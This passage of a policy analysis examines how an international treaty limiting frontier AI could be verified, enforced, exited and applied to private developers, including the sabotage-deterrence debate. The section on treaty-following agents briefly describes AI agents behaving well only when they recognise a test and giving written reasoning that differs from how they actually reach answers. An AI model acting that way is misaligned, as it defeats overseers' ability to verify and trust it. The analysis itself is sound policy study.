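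Scher and Thiergart consider such inspections technically feasible today. Inspectors would see the size, layout and physical security of a site but would not need to see any code. Inspections would be easier if chips were in fewer buildings, and companies could still own the chips and rent them out as they do now. The main obstacle is political, since governments would have to let rivals into buildings they increasingly regard as strategic assets.

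A count also doesn't show whether a chip is answering customers' questions or training a banned model.

### Monitoring what the chips do

The main approach to verification is compute accounting. An operator declares what its chips have done, inspectors check the declaration, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

A lower compute threshold requires more accurate accounts of chip use. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans runs starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, which by its arithmetic an H100 chip can reach in 280,000 hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors who could account for only 96% of those hours could not rule out a banned run, because the missing 4% would be 288,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues aim to verify rules on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, which is easier. Two thousand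 H100s running for two months would do about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit.

The table compares four ways to check an operator's declaration. Scher and Thiergart examine one of them, limits on connection speed, in detail. The assessments of the other three come from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran, in the most detail | Models, code and data, if the protection fails | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
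| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The same secrets, as they pass between chips | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running part of the declared work | Whether the declared work happened and accounts for the total computing | Power use, and samples of code and data | Could fit existing chips; needs a separate cluster that both sides trust |
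| Limits on connection speed between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together | Very little, since inspectors need no code | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |

Limiting connection speed looks like the best place to start. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across several groups. The operator could not use those chips for large training runs, even ones the treaty permits, but inspectors would never have to look at its models.

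Barnett notes that if states trust no verification method, they could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would reveal almost nothing about a company's models, but the chips would earn no money. States may therefore have to give up some commercial use of their chips to keep more secret.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can report things that no sensor would detect, such as what a project is for, and a large training run needs many people. Baker and colleagues judge whistleblower programmes and interviews to be relatively simple, and whistleblower programmes to be ready to use. They can't say how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In a country that imprisons leakers, a lack of reports would be little evidence of compliance.

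Article IX of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty shows how intrusive verification could become. To check a ban on certain AI research, an international agency could interview scientists, monitor where they work and live, and place auditors inside selected organisations. Its reports would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The number of people to monitor might be manageable. The draft's notes cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget to develop a frontier model. Barnett thinks that with so few top researchers, a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret project unnoticed.

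Monitoring where scientists go seriously restricts people who have done nothing wrong, and interviews could expose research ideas that are more valuable than the chips. Auditors with long-term access would resemble the embedded evaluators that some developers might accept voluntarily.

### Intelligence and the 10,000-chip figure

Spy agencies can look for violations without the other state's consent, which is why satellites were so important to Cold War arms control. But agencies can miss violations, and what they do find can be hard to use as proof. An agency that publishes its evidence may expose its sources, and other governments may not believe evidence they can't examine.

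It also works better against open societies. A rival can learn a lot about American data centres from the country's free press, public permits and company filings. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, and favoured inspections partly for that reason.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. A facility at that threshold draws about 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat, so it needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels.

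The evidence for the figure is thin. It comes from one open-source project, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found all the facilities above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They did little work on deliberate concealment, and conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Their study does not cover legal, commercial and sovereignty barriers, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

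Even taken at face value, the figure is too high for verifying a strict treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold about 600 times lower. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in little more than a day. Satellites are much more useful for verifying a high cap, such as one that only the world's largest data centres could reach.

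Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall. But if a treaty tracked every new chip, the search would only have to cover chips that existed when the treaty began, so it could eventually end.

### Companies have secrets too

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection poses few risks when the sites belong to civilian firms with no role in national security. Frontier developers no longer fit that description well, and they have valuable secrets of their own, so private ownership may not make inspection easier.

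An inspector with enough access to check a training run could see how a company trains its models, which may be its main advantage over competitors. The model's weights are even more sensitive, since anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to develop it. Inspecting a cloud company could also expose files belonging to its customers, who include hospitals, banks and foreign governments. Customers of an American company, for example, have not agreed to let a Chinese inspector see their files.

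A government that fears spies and companies that fear competitors may both refuse the disclosures a treaty would require. Their objections will often reinforce each other, because a developer can present its trade secrets as national assets. That argument would be reasonable for model weights, since a rival government could use stolen weights for cyberattacks.

But some companies might gain from inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how a buyer uses exported chips, they could replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules, and chipmakers could sell more.

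Treaties have dealt with confidential business information before, including in inspections of chemical plants. For AI, the simplest arrangement is a neutral inspectorate that sees the sensitive material but reports only whether the state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but both sides have to trust the inspectorate, and the weapons inspections in Iraq suggest that such trust is hard to secure.

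Some technical methods, roughly the digital equivalents of the sensor at the missile factory, are meant to reduce the need for that trust. With confidential computing, a protected area of a chip runs only code that both sides have approved and reveals only the agreed result. Inspectors could test a model for dangerous abilities without seeing its weights, then check that the company was giving its customers the same model. Another option is to re-run samples of declared work on a small cluster that both sides have examined and guard together.

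They are also much more complicated than that sensor. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government with physical access to them. Each side would also suspect the other of building a backdoor into the equipment. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect the technical methods to remain vulnerable until engineers have built them and experts have tried hard to break them. Research on privacy-preserving inspection is therefore worth funding now, but the methods do not yet give a company good reason to admit inspectors.

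### AI agents that follow treaties

AI might also reduce how much inspectors need to see. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their government unless an instruction would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would work out which clauses applied and how, and it would refuse if the risk of a violation was too high. If states could prove that their agents worked this way, they would need fewer inspectors to watch what the agents did.

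The idea could matter a lot if AI takes over most AI research, because a government would find it harder to run a banned project with agents that refused to help. But the article considers agents that states use and sets aside those of private companies, which do most of this research.

The proposal also moves the verification problem to the agents themselves. Each government would have to show that its agents follow the treaty and that nobody has changed them since the last check. It could publish the treaty text and instructions it gives them, but others would still need proof that the agents were using those versions. An agent may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Its written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to how it reaches its answers, either. In one experiment the article describes, models correctly explained how lawyers identify customary international law, then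 used a different method to reach their answers.

Governments could instead test the agents on many cases and accept them if they consistently gave acceptable answers, much as people assess a judge by past decisions. That might be good enough for trade rules, but it is weaker for a treaty against dangerous AI, which would rely on the good behaviour of the technology it was meant to control. Scher and Thiergart think such agents are probably feasible at 2024 levels of capability after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult to build with much more capable systems.

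### Does verification have to catch everything?

Some governments would keep their military data centres closed to inspectors, which is a reason for pessimism about verification. Barnett adds that classified research programmes raise the same problem, and that secrecy is a problem even if a state is hiding nothing forbidden, because rivals cannot know that. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states may do better to regulate behaviour, such as attacks on another country's systems, than to limit what each country possesses. Rules on behaviour need much less inspection, but other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Such rules therefore suit cyberattacks better than a model that might permanently escape human control.

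Optimists reply that inspectors need only one method of detection to work. If a violation faced six independent checks, each with a 30% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88%. Real checks would not be fully independent, since a government that controls a secret site can also control who works there. But even much lower odds could deter a state that had a lot to lose. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

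Whether partial detection is enough depends on *G*, the prize for cheating. A government gains little by evading a light duty such as incident reporting, but even a 90% chance of being caught might not deter one that expected that superintelligence would protect it from punishment. Scher and Thiergart therefore want verification and enforcement together to make violations far harder, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times longer.

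A compromise may also be possible at military sites. If inspectors tracked chips from the factory, they could count how many entered a closed base without going inside. They could then work out the largest training run the base could carry out, though a rival would also learn how much computing power the armed forces had. If the treaty's cap on training runs were high, the count would be enough to show that a base with few chips could not exceed it. If the cap were as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the count would help only if the base had almost no chips.

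## Enforcement and withdrawal

If inspectors catch a great power breaking a treaty, no world authority can make it stop. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China likewise rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Enforcing an AI treaty would therefore depend on what the other parties were able and willing to do.

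### Why states keep their promises

States keep most of their treaty promises, and scholars disagree about what this shows. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that governments generally mean to comply with treaties they helped write. In the scholars' view, failures usually result from unclear rules, a lack of money or skill, or the time that change takes. They recommended clarifying the rules, helping states that struggle, and continuing to press governments to explain themselves. In 1995, for example, Russia admitted that it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on schedule. The other parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted its exports but also helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

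Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), accept that compliance is high even with little enforcement, but think this is misleading evidence because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Every state would comply today with a cap on training runs at 10³⁰ FLOP, even without inspections, because a run that size would occupy all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips for over a year, if each performed like an H100. Treaties that demand more tend to provide for more enforcement. In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between the two was 0.74.

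Both accounts would apply to a strict AI cap. A company might miscount its training compute, or a government might lack the staff to check, and it would be foolish to punish either as a cheat. But some violations are deliberate. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. It understood the rules and could have followed them. The more a state has to give up under a cap, the more likely it is to break it deliberately, so Downs and colleagues are the better guide to a cap, and Chayes and Chayes to incident reporting.

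### From publicity to force

| Response | Who can apply it | Is it credible against the United States or China? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Any government, inspectorate or newspaper | Yes, but it does limited harm | Exposing intelligence sources |
| Loss of treaty benefits | The other parties | Yes, if the benefits are valuable | The treaty unravels |
| Trade measures | Large economies acting together | Partly | Retaliation |
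| Chip denial | The United States and the other chip-supplying states | Partly against China, hardly against the United States | The target builds its own supply chain |
| Broad sanctions | Mainly the United States, the EU and China | Partly, since both can hit back | Worldwide economic damage |
| Sabotage | States with strong cyber forces | Yes, though the effect may be brief | Escalation after a mistake |
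| Force | Mainly the United States and China | Doubtful, since both have nuclear weapons | Nuclear war |

Publicity can help enforce a treaty even against a great power. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on the companies responsible, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. But it had much less to gain from illegal insulating foam made with CFC-11 than it would from a frontier AI model.

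The most natural penalty for breaking a treaty is for the other side to stop complying too. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend or end a treaty. The threat is credible because a state whose rival is racing to build advanced AI will usually want to race as well, but carrying it out destroys the treaty. Parties could instead withhold smaller benefits, such as shared safety research or access to models, but the United States and China would miss these least.

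The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties to make staying out expensive. From 1990, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. They later banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-party could escape the bans by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, which gave the remaining countries another reason to join. Every UN member eventually joined, though industry's substitutes for the chemicals also made joining cheaper.

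Such trade measures would be harder to apply to AI. The ozone negotiators considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and the parties decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty with almost all goods, since a car designed with a banned model looks like any other car. Customs officers also cannot stop a model that people use over the internet. Trade measures could still lead smaller countries to join, since they depend more on foreign markets than the two superpowers do.

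Chips are easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten think denying countries access to them is technically feasible because a secret factory could not currently make frontier chips. By default, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues allows chip sales to parties and bars them to non-parties. It has stricter rules for chipmaking machines. Selling these even to a party requires the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build up its factories and then leave.

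American export controls already deny China many of the best chips, so a threat to withhold chips would deter it less. Relaxing the controls when China joined the treaty would give Beijing something to lose. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would hesitate to cut off the United States because they rely on its military protection. Cutting off supply would also not affect the chips a violator already has, which would remain useful for several years.

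Wider economic pressure would hurt both sides. In April 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare-earth metals and magnets. Some carmakers had to pause production within weeks, and the two governments agreed to a truce by June. The United States can do similar damage to China, so each government would hesitate to start a long fight over a violation it could not prove publicly.

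Announcing penalties in advance might make them more credible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems, calls the lack of a US deterrence strategy for AI a significant gap. It recommends that the US commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. That strategy would protect American AI, but a treaty could also announce penalties in advance for breaking a shared limit.

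### The ladder in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set out a sequence of responses with very short deadlines. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council then finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring or restrict the state's AI activities
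- make the state give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities

Protective Actions are a last resort. Except in an emergency, parties should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that attacks must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seek territory or regime change, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

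The procedure is weakest against the United States and China, because the council acts by consensus and either country can block a finding against itself. Neither needs the council's approval to attack, since any party with credible evidence may take Protective Actions, which the council reviews only afterwards. The attacker could also veto a critical review. Enforcement between the two superpowers therefore depends on what each is prepared to do alone. The earlier draft in *If Anyone Builds It* has a council that votes by majority, so it could find against a superpower, but it would have no better way of making one obey.

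Scher and colleagues justify these attacks under the right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far that right allows a state to strike first. Training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and an AI treaty could not remove a non-party's legal protection from attack.

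The draft's precedents are the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea tested one in 2006, and sanctions followed but did not stop its programme. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous than the attacks on Iran or Iraq, so the threat of force is much more believable against a small country that hosts a rogue project.

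### Deterrence without a treaty

States could also threaten sabotage without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

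"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that superintelligence might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by neutralising rivals' nuclear weapons, and that no state could rely on another's promise not to use that advantage. A small lead could become decisive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without human help. Recursion could also lead to a loss of control, which would threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to wreck any project to build superintelligence. They also have the means, because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax and the chip supply chain is fragile. If every state expects rivals to wreck its project, racing becomes much less attractive.

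The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff, but the two work differently. In a simple model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike costs *I* and has a probability π of disarming the enemy. If it succeeds, the attacker wins a prize *V*, and if it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. Striking pays only if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

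With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 102 when the chance of success is 50%, or 910 when it is 10%. Well-protected missiles therefore deter a strike. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no equivalent of those missiles. Once a rival controls a sufficiently powerful AI, nobody can punish that rival, so a threat has to take effect before the project succeeds.

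That conclusion depends on AI being able to defeat nuclear forces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to keep those forces safe even from superintelligence. If he is right, losing the race is less disastrous and sabotage less tempting. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

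Critics doubt that governments would know when to attack. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival can pass any threshold without an obvious violation. Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that poor visibility and sudden progress could take states by surprise.

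In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that recursion is a usable red line and that, in most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold is. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a laboratory can automate its research without outsiders noticing, whereas a power grid failure is obvious to everyone.

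Sabotage might also only delay a project. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers can restart training from a saved copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both kept going. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, add that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well risk the attack.

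Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. They say the threat would force that state to spend money on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods. This is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody would race. To stop a determined state, rivals would have to threaten things it values besides its AI project, and Abecassis considers such threats far more likely to cause a war.

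*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that protecting projects better against cyberattacks and other sabotage could make matters worse, because rivals would then have only missiles left to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since spies and cyber forces already prepare such sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence, which would make a mistaken attack easier to justify.

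Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025) questions whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn such a lead into an overwhelming one. Other strategists would reduce the value of winning. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes greater resilience, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

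Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to a treaty, because the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis objects that without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. He would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at chip factories or large data centres, which outsiders can see. The MIRI draft does roughly this, so in practice it combines a treaty with MAIM.

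### Leaving a treaty

Most treaties let states leave, so a state that wants to escape its duties may not need to cheat. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Lennart Finke, July 2026) surveys the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, ending the treaty no earlier than 1936 | Japan |
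| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, though many states dispute its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | Nobody |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation |
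| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | 12 months | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

None of these treaties specifies what would have to happen in the world for the whole agreement to end. They have expiry dates, rules for individual withdrawal or both. That is a problem for an AI cap, which most advocates want to lift once development is safe. Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing or ending one:

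- **No condition.** The cap stays until all parties agree to end it. This is simple, but a state that changes its mind may cheat.
- **A fixed date.** Everyone can verify it and it has plenty of precedent. But the danger may not have passed, and developers can prepare to race on the day the cap expires.
- **Extraordinary events.** Each state may leave if events threaten its supreme interests. This protects sovereignty best, but the state itself judges whether the condition holds.
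- **No serious incidents.** These are fairly easy to count, but someone could stage one to prolong the cap. A quiet period under the cap also says little about what would happen without it.
- **A joint global project.** Development resumes under shared control. This would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and any state whose participation was essential could hold out.
- **Progress in safety.** This tracks the danger best, but nobody yet knows how much progress is enough.

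Finke would postpone the decision. The cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. This spares negotiators an argument they cannot settle today, but it favours a party that wants to race, which could refuse to agree and wait for the cap to end.

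Finke would also let a party leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. The notice period is meant to be short enough for parties to stay ahead of a state outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one frontier data centre took only about four, so Finke chose the shorter period. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could plausibly catch up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

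Four months' notice therefore protects a party from an outsider but does little to protect the parties from one another. If the United States or China left, it would already have its data centres and could start a banned training run the day its notice expired. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After that it would still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the historical precedents they found. A superpower leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first.

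An easy exit makes a treaty more attractive to join, because a government that is unsure about AI risk can sign without committing its successors forever. It also makes each member's promise less reliable. In an assurance game, each side holds back only if it is confident that the other will, and an easy exit could leave them without enough confidence to do so.

Leaving out the exit clause would not fully solve this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause, but it can sometimes invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider close to overtaking the parties might count as such a change. Under the 1922 naval treaty, one state's notice ended the treaty for everyone. This prevented any state from leaving and still benefiting from the others' restraint, but it also meant that Japan's departure ended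 the whole agreement.

Scher and colleagues also suggest making withdrawal physically difficult. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres to shut them down permanently, require chips to have licences that several states must renew, or move important data centres to third countries. These measures would make promises much more credible, but they would also let either side threaten the other's hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

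### Whether a response could come in time

A penalty can stop a violation only if it takes effect before the violator benefits. According to the MIRI draft's calculations, 100,000 H100s that were already connected could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, in about 12 days. Turning the resulting model into a decisive advantage would take longer. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that recursion would take months to years, which would leave some time to respond, but Abecassis thinks recursion could take only days or weeks.

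Sanctions usually work much more slowly. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept the main deal until 2015. In 2012, America and Europe imposed harsher measures on Iran's oil trade. An interim deal followed more than a year later, in late 2013, and a change of president in Tehran helped. China's rare-earth restrictions worked within weeks, but they won a trade truce that did not require either side to give up anything it thought essential to its survival.

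The prospect of sanctions could still deter a government that expected to need foreign trade for decades, but it would be unlikely to deter one that expected to be dominant within a year. To enforce a strict cap, the parties would therefore need to slow violations down or arrange a faster response in advance.

Destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain would do the most to slow a violator, who might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this because it would also end many safe uses of AI. Shutdown switches would be much faster than sanctions. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut power to a whole monitored data centre from a single point, but a great power could use its own soldiers to guard that point if it were on its territory.

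Speed matters much less for lighter duties, such as reporting AI incidents. If a government hides an incident, the others have time to find out, publicise it and stop sharing their own warnings.

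## How a treaty between states reaches a private developer

Sanctions, chip controls and withdrawal clauses act on governments, but companies decide which frontier models to train and when to release them. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) reports that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Since companies cannot join treaties, a developer that trains a model above a treaty's cap has not broken the treaty. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, was non-binding and only encouraged the private sector to follow existing law.

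International law sometimes applies to private actors directly. International courts try individuals for war crimes, and companies that want to mine the deep seabed sign contracts with an international authority. Nothing similar exists for AI, so a treaty would have to reach developers through each party's national law.

### From the treaty to the company

Suppose the parties promise that nobody will train a model above a certain threshold without a licence. Each party's legislature then has to turn that promise into a statute that gives a regulator the power to issue licences, check on developers and punish those that train without one, and any of these steps can fail.

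The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires checks on civilian chemical companies. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue detailed rules for companies until the end of 1999. International inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000. During a similar three-year delay, AI developers could train several generations of frontier models.

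Congress also weakened the inspections. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A law on AI could contain similar exceptions for training records or model weights.

Such gaps do not excuse a state under international law. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, which a UN body of legal experts completed in 2001, set out when a state is responsible for breaking its obligations. They are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as settled law. Under the articles, a federal state is responsible for the actions of its regional governments. For example, the United States would be responsible if a California law kept treaty inspectors out of a laboratory there.

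Exemptions for defence and national security are another weak point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that they recur across the domestic AI rules in its sample. Governments often don't publish their rules for those areas, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. If a treaty covered military training runs but the domestic statute did not, a developer with a defence contract could carry out a run that the treaty bans without breaking any law that applied to the developer.

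The penalty also has to be large enough to deter developers. The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the cap is €1.5 billion. If the regulator caught half of all violations, the expected fine would be €750 million, and a developer that hoped to earn more than that from a banned model could treat the fine as a business cost. Losing the licence to sell any frontier model would be a much heavier penalty, but a government may hesitate to impose it on a company whose models its hospitals and army use.

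### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state breaks international law if some conduct is attributable to it and that conduct violates one of its obligations. Attribution means the legal rules that decide when a private actor's conduct counts as the state's own. The International Law Commission starts from the position that it does not, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Four of its articles matter most for AI:

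- **Article 4** covers organs of the state. Whatever a government AI laboratory does in its official role is the state's own conduct.
- **Article 5** covers bodies that use governmental powers given to them by law. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests count as acts of the state but its ticket sales do not. A private auditor with a legal power to block a model's release might be in the same position.
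- **Article 8** covers people or companies that act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11** covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Funding or owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support of the contra rebels, but not for everything they did, because it had not controlled each operation. Another tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible when a state-owned oil company seized property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. A Chinese developer with state shareholders, or an American one with Pentagon contracts, therefore does not automatically act for its government. If the government ordered a particular training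 run, that run would count as the state's own act, but other states would have to prove the order.

A treaty can change this starting point, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did by making states responsible for private activities in space and requiring states to authorise and supervise them. A similar clause in an AI treaty would make the United States responsible for a banned training run by OpenAI as if a federal agency had carried it out. Governments accepted the space rule when hardly any company could reach orbit. To accept it for AI now, they would have to guarantee the conduct of companies that already do most of the development. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more modest rule that would make states responsible for the AI agents they deploy themselves.

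### The duty to take reasonable measures

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by private actors under its jurisdiction. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own failure, even if the private actor's conduct is not attributable to it. If a crowd seizes an embassy, for example, the host state is not responsible for the crowd's actions, but in the International Law Commission's view it is responsible for failing to protect the building.

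In the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that private Spanish and Finnish companies planned to build on Uruguay's side of a shared river. The court said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators. If a project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that the project's environmental impact is assessed beforehand, though each state can largely decide what the assessment contains.

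The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform a joint river commission before giving the projects their first environmental approval. Information from the companies could not replace information from the government. On pollution, Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, reports that the judges found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had lacked due diligence. The Finnish company's mill had been running since 2007, and the court let it continue.

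By analogy, a government would have to assess the risks of a dangerous training run before the run started and warn other governments itself, even if the developer had published a safety report. But Argentina waited four years for its judgment, so a state that went to court over a frontier model would probably get a ruling long after the model's release.

The ICJ's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) applied the duty to climate change. It found that a state can be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, such opinions do not bind states but are highly persuasive, and all fifteen judges supported this one.

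The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change contains little about companies. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) calls it rather restrained on that subject, especially compared with an opinion the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had just issued. A commentary from the University of Auckland suggests that this could be a strength, because it keeps attention on governments, which have most of the legal duties. That is a fair point for AI too, but only if governments are able and willing to control their developers.

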